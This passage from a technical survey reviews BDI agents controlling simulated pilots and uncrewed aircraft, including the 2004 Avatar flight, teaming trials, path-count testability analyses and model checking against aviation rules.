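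*Towards Supporting Psychologically Plausible Variability in Agent-Based Human Modelling* describes the first steps, which were parameters that adjust how the agent processes information and guidelines for writing suitable plans and beliefs. Different settings can produce different individuals from one plan library. Evertsz, Ritter and colleagues (2008), in *CoJACK*, added a layer of moderators, which change the agent's performance to represent its physical condition and emotions. Ritter, Bittner and colleagues give a fuller account in *CoJACK*, describing the system as combining JACK's readable plans with features of more detailed models of the mind, including predictions of how long thinking takes and a capacity for error.

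Suppose two simulated pilots have the same plans and see the same enemy approaching at 600 metres a second. The rested pilot chooses a plan in half a second and the tired one in two seconds, so the enemy is 900 metres closer when the tired pilot chooses. If the tired pilot also forgets that its wingman has left, it might choose a plan for attacking as a pair. Such limits could therefore change both which tactic an agent uses and when it uses it, though the agent still draws on the plans it was given.

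Evertsz, Ritter and colleagues reported initial results from dTank, a simple simulated battle. The moderators had what the researchers called interesting effects, and the variation was repeatable, so an analyst can run the same tired pilot against two radars. But repeatability does not establish that the simulated pilot slows down or makes mistakes as a tired person would. AOS Group, which makes JACK, describes CoJACK on its product page as a testable theory of cognition. The obvious test would be to compare its errors with those of real pilots after a long flight.

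## How the agents controlled uncrewed vehicles

In 2004, after more than a decade of work with agents in simulators, DSTO and Agent Oriented Software flew a small uncrewed aircraft with a JACK agent aboard. CoJACK's designers had to add delay and error to their simulated pilots, but an uncrewed aircraft already has both because its sensors are inaccurate, its radio can fail and its computer may be slow.

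### The autopilot and the agent

*An Intelligent Agent Based Autonomous Mission Management System for UAVs* (Gunetti, 2011) starts from what a pilot does when asked to photograph several places. The pilot takes the order, checks the weather and air traffic, prepares a flight plan, flies it, and changes it if a storm or a fault interferes. An ordinary autopilot can already hold the aircraft's attitude and speed, and a flight management system can follow a route, but making the plan and changing it in the air are much harder to automate.

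Most designs therefore have two layers. The autopilot reads its sensors many times a second and moves the control surfaces. The agent above it works more slowly, choosing a goal and sending the autopilot a heading, an altitude or a *waypoint* (a position to fly to). DSTO's simulations already divided the work this way, so a developer could replace the physics model with an autopilot.

The split also protects the aircraft, because the autopilot keeps the wings level even if the agent stops or takes too long to decide. But the agent can request only manoeuvres that the autopilot accepts, so the spiral in the evasion plan described earlier would be impossible with an autopilot that could fly only from point to point.

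Gunetti's own design has three Soar agents above the autopilot. One turns the mission's objectives into a flight plan, another revises the plan when the situation changes, and the third converts it into commands. The design ran only in simulation. Gunetti had first tried Soar agents on the health of jet engines, where they worked but had no clear advantage over conventional software. Gunetti thought this was probably because a pilot with a failing engine has few actions to choose from. The same reasoning applies to a BDI agent, since a large plan library is of little use when only two or three actions are possible.

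### The automated wingman

Agent Oriented Software's first proposal for uncrewed aircraft was a way for the pilot of a crewed fighter to instruct one. *The automated wingman* (Wallis, Rönnquist and colleagues, 2002) addressed a problem that DSTO's analysts knew well. Fighter pilots could easily read a BDI plan, but writing one took an experienced BDI programmer working beside a pilot. Wallis and colleagues wanted to remove the need for the programmer.

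One proposal was a simplified programming environment that gives the pilot two kinds of building block: tactical actions, and events that the aircraft's sensors can detect. The pilot joins these into a plan and sends it to the uncrewed aircraft, which carries it out alongside common-sense behaviour that programmers have supplied.

For example, a pilot might combine "stay 5 km to my left", "a radar locks on to you" and "turn away" into an instruction to keep station until a radar locks on and then turn away. Common sense would include avoiding the ground on the way, which the pilot should not have to mention, just as a leader does not mention it to a human wingman.

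In SWARMM, analysts completed the plan library before the mission began, whereas here a pilot could add a plan during the mission, after learning something that no analyst had known. The building blocks for these plans are still fixed in advance. If the sensors cannot tell a tanker from a bomber, the pilot cannot write a plan that treats them differently. A pilot in a hurry may also leave out the same things that analysts did. For example, the instruction above does not cover what the wingman should do after turning away, so the wingman might never come back.

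Wallis and colleagues called their design a first step, and it remained a simulation. Gunetti describes an alternative from the same period, a 2004 system by Valenti and colleagues that let a pilot assign tasks, such as searching an area or attacking a target, to an uncrewed aircraft in ordinary spoken language. Speaking is quicker than assembling blocks, but that system could not manage several tasks at once. A plan with triggers can at least record what to do about a radar while the wingman is busy with something else.

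### The Codarra Avatar flight

The Avatar, made by the Australian company Codarra Advanced Systems, was a hand-launched reconnaissance aircraft weighing about 5 kg. An electric motor powered it for about an hour, and it landed by parachute. It carried a GPS receiver, a barometric altimeter and an airspeed sensor, and could communicate with its ground station from about 10 km away.

DSTO's Air Vehicles Division led the project. According to Gunetti, the division wanted a test bed for research and did not plan to make the Avatar operational. Its research questions included how to check autonomous software and whether models of human thought made good controllers. Agent Oriented Software supplied the agent, which ran on a Hewlett-Packard iPAQ handheld computer connected to the aircraft's existing autopilot.

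The flight took place in 2004 over the Australian Army's Graytown range, north of Melbourne. The aviation magazine Flight International gave the length of the course as 2 km. The basic mission was to fly north for about a kilometre to a waypoint called Alpha, turn round and come back. Two optional waypoints lay about 500 metres from the track, one to the east and one to the west. At a decision point on the way north, the agent had to work out which it could reach sooner in the wind, and go there instead.

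The agent did this correctly. It turned the aircraft towards the quicker waypoint, reached it and returned to the launch area. The work was divided like this:

| Part of the flight | Who or what controlled it |
|---|---|
| Launch | A person, by hand |
| Climb to 400 feet (about 120 metres) | Ground control |
| Holding course and altitude | Autopilot |
| Estimating the wind and choosing a waypoint | JACK agent |
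| Turning towards the waypoint | Autopilot, on the agent's command |
| Descent | Parachute |

The wind estimate came from a comparison of two velocities. The airspeed sensor and the aircraft's heading give its velocity through the air, and GPS gives its velocity over the ground. The difference is the wind:

$$\mathbf{w} = \mathbf{v}_{\text{ground}} - \mathbf{v}_{\text{air}}$$

Suppose, with invented speeds, that the aircraft points north and flies at 15 metres a second through the air, while GPS shows it moving north at 15 metres a second and east at 5. The wind is then blowing towards the east at 5 metres a second. If the two waypoints are each 500 metres away, one directly east and the other directly west, the aircraft would reach the eastern one in 500 ÷ 20 = 25 seconds and the western one in 500 ÷ 10 = 50 seconds, so the agent should turn east.

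The choice of waypoint would not have brought the aircraft home any sooner. Suppose the launch area is 500 metres south of the decision point. The flight back takes 64 seconds from the eastern waypoint, partly against the wind, and 39 seconds from the western one, with the wind behind the aircraft. The whole detour lasts 89 seconds either way. The agent reached a waypoint quickly, as its task required, but getting the aircraft back early would have required a different test.

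One aircraft flew, and it chose once between two destinations that people had given it, a much smaller decision than the patrol aircraft's choice among three ways of identifying a vessel. Still, unlike the simulations, the test gave good evidence that a JACK agent could run on a cheap handheld computer, read real sensors and command a real autopilot without disrupting the flight. The press and Gunetti describe only one success, so their accounts are not enough to judge how reliable the system was.

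Andrew Lucas, the managing director of Agent Oriented Software, looked forward to one operator controlling ten aircraft. The company intended to start within the next 12 months with two aircraft that could communicate with each other. Gunetti's account, written seven years later, describes only the single aircraft.

### Two ways to design the controller

DSTO's researchers built two designs of the Avatar's agent, both written in an agent language. Karim and Heinze (2005) compared them in *Experiences with the design and implementation of an agent-based autonomous UAV controller*. The first design added a layer on top of the flight control system to manage the mission, much as an engineer would extend any autopilot.

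The second followed the *observe-orient-decide-act* loop, a model of human decision making by John Boyd, an American fighter pilot and strategist. In this model, a person takes in information, works out what it means, chooses what to do and acts, then starts again. On the Avatar's course, observing would be reading GPS and airspeed, orienting would be using them to work out the wind and two flight times, deciding would be choosing the waypoint, and acting would be sending it to the autopilot.

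The loop seems more elaborate than such a simple choice needs, but it would let a designer later improve one stage without changing the others, for instance by adding a camera that could see cloud over one of the waypoints. It also describes the agent's reasoning in the terms that military staff use for their own. Karim and Heinze reported preliminary findings that the human model was feasible and useful. This is modest support from a group that had spent years modelling human pilots.

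### The claim of a world first

In the month of the flight, Steve Nichols reported in *Flight Daily News* that Agent Oriented Software called it the world's first truly autonomous flight under the control of an intelligent agent. Flight International called it a first for civilian uncrewed aircraft because the Avatar had changed its own flight plan. The "civilian" label is odd because a defence organisation arranged the flight over an army range.

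Other groups were also working on autonomous aircraft. At the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory in the United States, Bamberger, Watson and colleagues (2006), in *Flight Demonstrations of Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Swarming Concepts*, reported experiments between 2001 and 2005 with small uncrewed aircraft that cooperated with no person in the loop. In Sweden, Doherty, Haslum and colleagues (2004) described a prototype software architecture for autonomous aircraft, from a project that Linköping University had started in 1997. Their paper appeared in the same year as the Avatar flight, but Gunetti cites later publications for the project's flight tests.

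Large military aircraft had also come close to changing their own plans. Gunetti uses a scale of autonomy that the American engineer Bruce Clough proposed in 2002, which runs from 0 (remotely controlled) to 10 (needs no supervision). At level 1 an aircraft carries out a planned mission, and at level 2 it can switch between several plans prepared in advance. Gunetti places the American Predator of 1996 and the Global Hawk of 2004 between levels 1 and 2. The Avatar's choice between two supplied waypoints would be near level 2.

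The broad claim depends almost entirely on what counts as "truly autonomous" and as an "intelligent agent". The narrower claim, that this was the first aircraft to change its route on the decision of a BDI agent, is believable, and neither the American nor the Swedish work contradicts it. It is also much less impressive to present at an air show, which is where Agent Oriented Software was when Nichols wrote about it.

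### Teams in Britain and Germany

A few years later, QinetiQ, the British company that had taken over much of the government's defence research, demonstrated in flight a system that could control several uncrewed aircraft and let them organise themselves. The Engineer's *Autonomy at Qinetiq* reported the demonstration as a world first. QinetiQ had already tried agents of this kind in human-in-the-loop simulation, where an operator set the tasks and the agents divided them up.

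The flights, from Boscombe Down in Wiltshire, used a BAC One-Eleven, a twin-jet airliner that QinetiQ had converted to stand in for an uncrewed strike aircraft. FlightGlobal (2006) reported that flights began in January 2006 with tests of automatic flight management alone, and that the team added capability in steps. This order was sensible because a fault in the autopilot would show up before any agent depended on it.

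In the later trial, described in Flight International's *RAF fighter pilot controls four strike aircraft in trial*, the pilot of a Tornado fighter commanded the One-Eleven and three simulated aircraft from a modified cockpit. The pilot sent them to search an area for moving ground targets, which were also simulated. The agents organised the search among themselves and sent pictures back by radio. The pilot then prioritised the targets and authorised the attacks, and the agents coordinated the bombing.

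The test pilot, Squadron Leader Andy Blythe, found this no harder than operating a sensor such as a targeting pod. That is useful evidence about workload, although it comes from one expert pilot who knew the system. The trial is weaker evidence about teamwork in the air, because three of the four team members were simulated aircraft, which lose radio contact only if someone programs them to.

The Avatar had to choose a destination by itself, while the British agents left the most serious choices to a person. This human check made omissions in the plan library less dangerous, because the pilot could refuse a proposed target that was really a farm vehicle. The press called QinetiQ's software "agent-based", a term that covers many designs besides BDI, so its success is not direct evidence that plan libraries work.

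The German electronics company ESG chose the BDI model for a team of uncrewed aircraft. In *OpCog*, Reichel, Hochgeschwender and Voos (2008) compared BDI with Soar and ACT-R, two architectures based on theories of human thought, and judged the other two too complex in syntax, too inflexible and weak at coordinating teams. BDI was well known and had plenty of tools, but its formal languages were hard for mission planners to read. ESG therefore described the aircraft's behaviour in BDI terms and then built it in COGNET/iGEN, a graphical tool for modelling human tasks.

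Three years later, Gunetti came to the opposite conclusion and thought Soar could do more than JACK. ESG had scored the systems against criteria that included what its staff already knew, and Gunetti was giving an opinion, so neither view is based on a head-to-head test.

ESG's aircraft had to find and identify missile sites. Some carried a radar, which could fix a target's position, and others a camera, which could tell what kind of target it was, so a pair with both sensors had to visit every target. The designers linked goals with two relations. BEFORE means that one goal has to be achieved once before another can start, and ALWAYS means that the first goal has to stay achieved while the aircraft pursue the second. For example, the aircraft must build a team before they can maintain it, and must maintain it while they search. If the enemy destroys one aircraft, maintaining the team fails,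 the search stops, and the others have to form a new team before they can search again.

An ALWAYS link serves the same purpose as a maintenance condition, but ESG's agent checked the whole goal hierarchy at every update and reset the goals' priorities, using the same procedure for every mission. An author who added a goal did not have to write a separate check for it.

The system ran only in simulation. An operator who watched the test cases found that the aircraft generally carried out the mission as required, but in larger scenarios their combined behaviour became so complex that Reichel and colleagues had difficulty evaluating it. They listed concerns about safety, reliability and predictability among the main reasons no aircraft with that much autonomy was yet in service. Gunetti also called for new ways to verify agents before anyone used them in safety-critical systems.

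### From robot cars to Jason

BDI agents were used on ground vehicles before aircraft. In 1994 researchers at the University of Michigan rewrote PRS in C++ as UM-PRS to control robot vehicles. Driving is a reasonable first step for such software because a ground vehicle that runs out of applicable plans can usually stop, while a fixed-wing aircraft has to keep flying.

Later experimenters have often used Jason, a free BDI language whose plans have the usual trigger, context condition and body. In *An Agent-oriented Ground Vehicle's Automation using Jason Framework*, Barros, Heringer and colleagues mention a 2011 platform for a small four-rotor helicopter that gave Jason agents sixteen new built-in actions, four of them for communication. In their own project, published in 2014, they automated a remote-controlled toy car. A Pentium IV computer ran the agent, and a cheap microcontroller switched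 the motors and read the GPS receiver.

The car drove ten metres in a straight line, with no obstacles, and stopped within a metre of its destination. Barros and colleagues took this as proof that their platform could automate any vehicle, but the test was far too limited to show that. It doesn't show that the platform could control an aircraft, for example, which cannot stop to wait for the next GPS reading.

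The agent's program is short enough to check by hand. Two plans respond to the goal of moving:

| Order in the program | Context condition | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| First | The vehicle is running | Go ahead, read the position, move again |
| Second | The vehicle is running and has arrived | Stop |

When the car arrives, both plans' context conditions hold. By default, Jason takes the first applicable plan in written order, so the program as printed would make the car go ahead and drive past its destination. The car did stop, so the program it ran presumably differed from the printed one. Swapping the two plans or adding "has not arrived" to the first plan's condition would correct the mistake.

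Barros and colleagues wrote their own code to link the agent to the motors. Robot builders now commonly use the Robot Operating System (ROS), a shared framework through which programs exchange messages, and researchers have connected several BDI languages to it. A Jason agent can then send a waypoint to a drone's autopilot as a ROS message. This saves a good deal of work, but what the agent can decide still depends on its plans.

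QinetiQ has since announced Britain's first jet-to-jet teaming between a crewed aircraft and an autonomous drone, in a programme that the Royal Navy hopes will add to its combat aviation. The word "autonomous", like "agent-based", does not specify what kind of software makes the decisions.

### Noisy sensors

The Avatar's designers had to obtain the wind from the aircraft's own instruments, whereas a simulator could have given it to the agent directly. If the compass is 5 degrees out while the aircraft flies north at 15 metres a second, the wind estimate will include a false sideways wind of 1.3 metres a second (15 × sin 5°). If the real wind is 0.5 metres a second towards the east, the agent may conclude that it is blowing west and turn the wrong way.

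On the Graytown course this error would have added about two seconds. It matters more when the agent is working out whether the aircraft can get home. Suppose the aircraft is 4 km downwind of its base and the agent estimates the wind at 5 metres a second when it is really 8. The agent expects the return to take 400 seconds, but it takes 571. If the aircraft has only the 400 seconds of battery that the agent's context condition requires, it will run out of power nearly three minutes short of the base.

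A plan's author can allow for sensor error by including a margin, but has to know how large the error can be, which depends on the aircraft. Sensor noise can also cause the repeated switching between plans described earlier. The Avatar's agent avoided this switching by comparing its two waypoints at a single decision point.

### Delay and limited computing

A plan that works in simulation can fail on a real aircraft if the real sensors report less often. If a GPS receiver gives one position a second and the aircraft flies at 15 metres a second, the reported positions are 15 metres apart. A plan that triggers within 5 metres of a decision point has only a 10-metre stretch of the flight path in which to trigger, so about one time in three no reading falls inside it and the plan never triggers. In a simulation that updates ten times a second, the positions are 1.5 metres apart and the fault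 does not appear. The plan's author can avoid the fault by triggering the plan when the aircraft has passed the point.

Nichols listed the loss of radio communication among the incidents that Agent Oriented Software's agents could handle with contingency plans. A lost radio link sends no message that could trigger such a plan, so the programmer has to add a timer that creates an event after, say, ten seconds of silence. If the timer is too short, the agent will abandon missions because of brief interference, and if it is too long, the aircraft may fly kilometres before the plan starts.

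Computing power was scarcer too. DSTO's air combat agents ran on workstations, in simulations that could wait for them to finish computing. The Avatar could carry at most 1.5 kg of extra equipment, and its handheld computer, an iPAQ, had to keep up with the flight. The flight shows that the iPAQ was fast enough for one comparison of two flight times. A team that had to share out targets or search a large library in the air would need much more computation.

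### Actions left half finished

Abandoning a plan can do more harm in a real vehicle than in a simulation, where the run continues and at worst the analyst has to restart it. The vehicle keeps carrying out its last command. In Barros and colleagues' car, "go ahead" sends a character that switches the motors on, and "stop" sends another that switches them off. If the agent drops its plan between the two, the car keeps driving until another plan or the microcontroller stops it, or until it hits something.

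If the Avatar's handheld had crashed just after ordering a new heading, the autopilot could have kept the aircraft flying on that heading. At 15 metres a second, the aircraft would have left its 10 km radio range in about 11 minutes, with most of its hour of battery life remaining. JACK's `fail()` method could not have helped, because it runs on the handheld.

The remedy has to be below the agent, in the autopilot, which a designer can program to circle or fly home if it receives nothing from the agent for some seconds. This rule is also a plan written in advance, and a very simple one. It does not take into account why the agent chose its last heading, so if the agent was flying around a storm or a closed area, the route home may lead straight through it.

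## Measuring what a plan library covers

Before an air force lets an agent fly a real aircraft, it will want to know how much the agent's plan library can handle. That could mean how many different behaviours the library can produce or how many situations it suits, and a library can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Researchers can count behaviours exactly, at least for simplified agents. Situations are much harder to count because they include ones the library's designers never thought of.

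### Counting the behaviours

Many developers suspected that agents were hard to test. Winikoff and Cranefield's *On the Testability of BDI Agent Systems* (2014) measured how hard by counting the *paths* through a goal-plan tree. A path is one complete sequence of the actions an agent attempts, with a record of which ones failed. Testing everything an agent can do requires at least one test for each path.

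Suppose a goal has two plans, each with a single action, *a* or *b*. The agent can succeed on its first try with either action, which gives two paths. It can fail with one and then succeed with the other, which gives two more. It can also fail with both, in either order, so there are six paths in all.

For larger trees, let *S* be the number of paths that end in success and *F* the number that end in failure. Each goal has *j* plans, and each plan above the lowest level has *k* sub-goals, which the agent pursues in order. Winikoff and Cranefield also allow for actions between the sub-goals, which this simpler version leaves out. A plan succeeds only if all its sub-goals do, and it fails at the first sub-goal that fails:

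$$S_{\text{plan}} = S_{\text{goal}}^{\,k} \qquad F_{\text{plan}} = F_{\text{goal}}\left(1 + S_{\text{goal}} + \dots + S_{\text{goal}}^{\,k-1}\right)$$

Without failure recovery, the agent picks one of the *j* plans and the goal succeeds or fails with it:

$$S_{\text{goal}} = j\,S_{\text{plan}} \qquad F_{\text{goal}} = j\,F_{\text{plan}}$$

With recovery, the agent tries other plans until one succeeds or none is left:

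$$S_{\text{goal}} = \sum_{i=1}^{j} \frac{j!}{(j-i)!}\,F_{\text{plan}}^{\,i-1}\,S_{\text{plan}} \qquad F_{\text{goal}} = j!\,F_{\text{plan}}^{\,j}$$

Here *i* is the number of plans the agent tries, the last of which succeeds, and the fraction is the number of ways to choose and order them. If the agent always tries its plans in the same order, the fraction and *j*! both become 1.

The patrol aircraft's library of 21 plans has *j* = 3 and *k* = 2. Assume that every plan is always applicable, that each lowest-level plan is one action that succeeds or fails, and that the agent does not retry failed plans. The counts then build up from the bottom of the tree:

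| Paths (success, failure) | No recovery | Recovery in a fixed order | Recovery in any order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest-level plan | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Sub-goal | 3, 3 | 3, 1 | 15, 6 |
| Top-level plan | 9, 12 | 9, 4 | 225, 96 |
| Identify the vessel | 27, 36 | 189, 64 | 12,571,875, 5,308,416 |
| Total | 63 | 253 | 17,880,291 |

In the last column, for example, a sub-goal can succeed in 3 + 6 + 6 = 15 ways, depending on whether the agent tries one, two or three plans, and it can fail in 3! = 6 ways. A top-level plan can therefore succeed in 15 × 15 = 225 ways and fail in 6 + 15 × 6 = 96 ways.

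An agent that always takes the first plan in the file would have 253 paths if every plan stayed applicable. Winikoff and Cranefield count every order in which plans can be tried because conditions change during a task. Their example is an agent that can go home by train, by bicycle if it isn't raining, or by bus. If it is raining and no train is due, the agent tries the bus. If there is a bus strike and the rain has stopped by then, it can cycle, although cycling comes before the bus in its list.

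To check their model, they built two small goal-plan trees in JACK and wrote a program that forced every choice and every failure. JACK produced the paths the model had predicted, 6 for one tree and 162 for the other. This is good evidence that the formulas describe how JACK recovers from failures, though only for simple plans.

### Why recovery makes testing hard

Even at 2,000 times real time, a simulator would need about two years to fly a two-hour patrol once for each of the 17.9 million paths. The number of paths grows much faster than the library. One of Winikoff and Cranefield's trees, with 42 plans and two plans for each goal, has 128 successful paths without recovery and more than six trillion with it.

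They compared this with ordinary programs that contain no loops. Such a program with 62 statements has at most about 7 billion paths, and typically fewer, while the 42-plan agent, which has 62 actions, has over 24 trillion.

Real libraries are less regular than these trees, so Winikoff and Cranefield also applied their formulas to an industrial system in which the car maker Daimler used BDI agents to manage business processes. The system's tree had 57 goals and, by their lowest estimate, about 1.6 trillion paths. Daimler's developers had reported that it was a big challenge to find context conditions that worked in all ten of their test scenarios.

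Failure recovery multiplies the paths, but it also makes the agent more reliable. For example, if each action fails 5 per cent of the time in a tree with three plans for each goal, three sub-goals in each plan and three levels of goals, the agent fails to reach its goal 72 per cent of the time without recovery and less than 1 per cent of the time with it. Switching recovery off would make the agent easier to test but would lose most of the benefit of writing alternative plans.

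### How much the count matters

Most of the 17.9 million paths contain many failures. Only 351 have two or fewer failed actions, and the aircraft identifies the vessel in all of them. Testing those first would be sensible, since a patrol with nine failed cameras and manoeuvres is unlikely. But this shortcut works less well for bigger libraries. Winikoff and Cranefield found that a tree with 273 plans still had more than 10<sup>47</sup> paths in which at most a tenth of the actions failed.

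Another objection is that testers rarely try to cover every path, even in ordinary software. A weaker standard, *all edges*, requires only that the tests take every branch of the program at least once. A program that makes ten yes-or-no decisions in a row has 1,024 paths, but two runs can cover all its edges, one with every answer yes and one with every answer no.

*How Testable are BDI Agents?* (Winikoff, 2016) calculates that this standard requires between 78 and 4,767 tests for the same four trees. *BDI Agent Testability Revisited* (Winikoff, 2017) gives figures about twice as high, from 141 to 10,777. Both sets of figures are small enough to be practical. Agents were still harder to test than most ordinary programs of the same size, but when Winikoff allowed the ordinary programs a realistic number of error handlers, one of the four agents needed fewer tests than they did.

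Covering all edges is a low standard for testing an agent, because the result of a plan can depend on what happened before it. A fly-past that works at the start of a patrol may fail after three other attempts have used up the fuel. Winikoff accepts this and describes the standard as a minimum. The number of tests an agent needs is probably between the two extremes, but these papers do not say where.

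Counting paths can also understate how much testing is needed, because a path does not include the values of variables. An aircraft that flies directly to the vessel and uses its infrared camera follows the same path in a light wind as in a gale. A tester could cover every path in calm weather and never discover that the aircraft runs short of fuel in strong wind.

Winikoff and Cranefield conclude that testing a whole BDI system cannot establish that it is correct. Among other things, they suggest accepting this and adding safeguards around the agent. They point out that nobody can guarantee a human pilot's behaviour in every situation either, and that airliners carry a co-pilot. An autopilot that flies the aircraft home when the agent stops communicating is a simple safeguard.

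### Five kinds of changed situation

The number of paths is a poor measure of how many situations a library suits. Giving the patrol aircraft a fourth way to read a vessel's name, from astern, would raise the number of paths from 17.9 million to 69.9 million with recovery in any order. But the aircraft would still have no applicable plan on the hazy day when it was short of fuel, because the new plan can be used only after the aircraft has chosen to fly past.

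The agent's response to a change in the situation is what matters. Suppose an uncrewed aircraft has to photograph a bridge so that engineers can decide whether trucks may cross it. It can do this from 3 km up if the sky is clear, or from 500 metres, below any cloud. It has two cameras and a plan to climb if it loses radio contact. This example includes one case of each kind of change.

| Kind of change | Example | What the agent does |
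|---|---|---|
| A changed value that the context conditions test | Cloud arrives before the agent has chosen a plan | It chooses the low pass |
| An event with its own plan | The radio goes silent | It climbs until contact returns |
| A failure with an alternative | The first camera jams | It uses the second camera |
| An applicable plan that defeats the order's purpose | Smoke hides the middle of the bridge | It takes the photograph, records a success and flies home |
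| A situation nobody described | Villagers hold up a sign saying that the bridge is mined | It takes the photograph and ignores the sign |

An analyst can find the first three kinds by reading the library, because its authors wrote down the condition, trigger or alternative. The analyst can also test these kinds by changing the weather, cutting the radio or making a camera fail. The path count deals mainly with the third kind.

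When smoke hides the bridge, nothing fails, so the agent's recovery rules never start. Winikoff and Cranefield make the same distinction between success and correctness. In their example, a traffic-control agent might achieve a goal by turning every signal at a junction green. A test that checks only whether the agent reached its goal would pass it. To notice the mistake, somebody has to compare the result with what the person who gave the order wanted.

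The villagers' sign is harder still, because the agent has no belief that can store it. An undescribed situation may also resemble one that the authors described. If the aircraft's software classified the villagers as enemy soldiers, the agent might start a plan for that event and act confidently on the mistake.

These kinds depend on the library as well as the world. Once an author adds a test for smoke, smoke becomes a changed value. Tambe's group made many such additions for its helicopters, and many of the troubles reported from American exercises belonged to the last two kinds until somebody wrote a rule for them. The commander that flew home alone had followed an applicable plan. TacAir-Soar's developers did not know about the missile batteries that shot down its pilots in 1994. Such accounts probably overstate the share of surprises, since researchers have less reason to publish a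 jammed camera that the agent handled well.

Gaps in coverage can cancel much of the benefit of recovery. When Winikoff and Cranefield assumed a 5 per cent chance that the agent would find no applicable plan each time it looked for one, the failure rate of the tree that had failed less than 1 per cent of the time rose to 12.8 per cent. Their calculation also assumes that actions fail independently, which favours the agent. For example, cloud that prevents an aircraft from reading a name from the left will also prevent it from reading the name from the right.

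An analyst can estimate coverage by drawing scenarios at random and counting how many go badly. If 300 scenarios all go well, the analyst can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of such scenarios would go badly. This estimate applies only to scenarios that the simulator can generate. If the simulator doesn't model smoke, more runs won't show how well the plans handle it.

### What model checking proves

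In their 1999 paper, Lucas and Goss gave the potential for verification as a reason to use BDI agents in critical systems, but they did not explain how to verify them. The best-developed method is *model checking*, in which a program examines every state that a system can reach and tests whether some property always holds. Ordinary model checking works on a simplified description of the system. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013), by Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, explains an alternative, *program model checking*, which runs the real program through all its possible executions but is typically much slower.

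Webster, Fisher and colleagues used a tool called Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF) to apply this to an uncrewed aircraft, in work published from 2011 that the survey *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots* (2025) still cites. According to *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2020), a BDI agent flew the aircraft, and the researchers checked its decisions against the Rules of the Air, which the UK Civil Aviation Authority sets for human pilots.

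The method has four steps:

1. The researchers translate a rule into a formula.
2. They write a model of the aircraft and its surroundings, which supplies the agent with beliefs.
3. The checker runs the agent's program with every combination of beliefs that the model allows.
4. It reports either that the formula always held or a sequence of events in which it did not.

For example, two aircraft that approach head-on should each turn right. A simplified version of the rule is

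$$\Box\,[\mathrm{BEL}(\text{head-on}) \supset \Diamond\,\text{turn right}]$$

The symbol □ means "always", so the formula requires that whenever the agent believes another aircraft is approaching head-on, it eventually turns right. If the check succeeds, the agent follows the rule under every order of events in the model. Ordinary tests cannot establish this because they cover only some of the possible runs.

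The proof does not rule out a collision. If the sensors miss the other aircraft, the agent never forms the belief, and the formula holds even if the two collide. It also holds if the agent turns too late, because it only requires a turn "eventually". Two aircraft 2 km apart that close at 100 metres a second meet in 20 seconds, but a turn after 30 seconds would still satisfy the formula. A researcher can add a time limit to the formula, but has to know that the limit matters.

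The researchers also choose which surroundings to model. If their model contains only one other aircraft at a time, the check doesn't cover what the agent does when two approach from different directions. They could add a second aircraft, but each addition multiplies the work. With ten yes-or-no beliefs that can change freely, the agent may face 1,024 combinations at each step and over a billion sequences in three steps. This growth, called *state explosion*, is a strong reason to keep the model small. Winikoff and Cranefield wrote in 2014 that model checking was promising but could handle only quite small agent systems.

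The rules are also too long to check in full. *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (2023) gives their length as about 15,000 words and describes turning all of them into formulas as impractical. Webster and colleagues checked a subset. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020) describes this type of analysis as necessary but not sufficient for confidence in an autonomous aircraft, much as a human pilot has to pass a test on the rules and many other tests.

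*An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) keeps the same approach. It recommends BDI agents partly because AJPF can check the same code that will run in operation, and doing so beforehand does not slow the agent down. One of its example properties is that an agent will eventually believe it has reached its goal location. A robot with a faulty position sensor could satisfy this in the wrong place. The paper also suggests translating formulas into ordinary language so that people without mathematical training can judge whether they express the right requirement. That would help with the weakest step, since the checker cannot detect a missing requirement.

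For the aircraft at the bridge, model checking could thoroughly cover cloud, radio silence and a jammed camera. It could also expose the problem with smoke if somebody included smoke in the model and wrote a formula requiring a clear picture of the whole bridge. An author who had thought of smoke could have added it to the plan's context condition, but the formula would still be useful because it applies to every plan, including those that colleagues write later. The proof would not cover the villagers' sign until somebody thought of it.

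### Did agents become harder to predict?

Lucas and Goss claimed that intelligent agents would fix the predictability of scripted opponents by offering a much richer set of behaviours, including team responses.

The two Norwegian papers, by Gorton and colleagues and Strand and colleagues, still describe simulated opponents as predictable. Strand and colleagues, citing a 2020 study by Toubman, write that this predictability invites pilots to exploit the opponents' weaknesses instead of pursuing the aims of the exercise. They add that the need for instructors to step in limits how complicated a scenario can be.

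Both papers come from the same group, so they are not independent. They also discuss hand-written models in general. Gorton and colleagues describe the usual product as a script, such as a decision tree or a finite state machine, and do not report a trial of BDI agents. Their findings show that hand-written opponents have remained predictable in practice but do not directly refute Lucas and Goss.

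An agent with 253 or 17.9 million possible behaviours can still be easy to predict, so the path count alone does not support Lucas and Goss. A trainee does not face all of those behaviours at once, and an agent that takes the first applicable plan will do the same thing whenever its beliefs are the same. Suppose a simulated fighter chooses its tactic according to whether its enemy is within 30 km, whether its wingman is present and whether a radar is tracking it. These conditions have only eight combinations, and a trainee can bring about several of them on purpose. After a few sessions, the trainee may know that tracking this opponent from 35 km always makes it turn away.

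A richer plan library makes trainees take longer to learn to predict the agent, because there are more combinations to learn. Agents that coordinate as a team should also be harder to predict than aircraft that each follow a separate script. Lucas and Goss were probably right on that narrower point. A designer can also let the agent choose at random when several plans apply. If three tactics are equally likely, a trainee who knows the library perfectly will guess correctly only one time in three. All three tactics must be sound in that situation, so the designer needs more knowledge from pilots.

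A fair test would put the same trainees against scripted and BDI opponents over several weeks and ask them, at set moments, what the enemy will do next. If their guesses improved as quickly against the BDI opponents as against the scripted ones, the richer behaviour would have made little difference to training. Neither Lucas and Goss nor the two Norwegian papers report an experiment like this.

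## Adding plans that nobody wrote by hand

The patrol aircraft that was short of fuel in haze had no usable plan because nobody had written one for that situation. Researchers have looked for plans in programs that work out a sequence of actions during the mission, records of which plans have worked, trial and error inside a simulator, and language models.

### Working out a plan during the mission

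A *planner* is a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading from the current situation to a goal. It needs a description of each action that lists what must be true beforehand and what the action changes.

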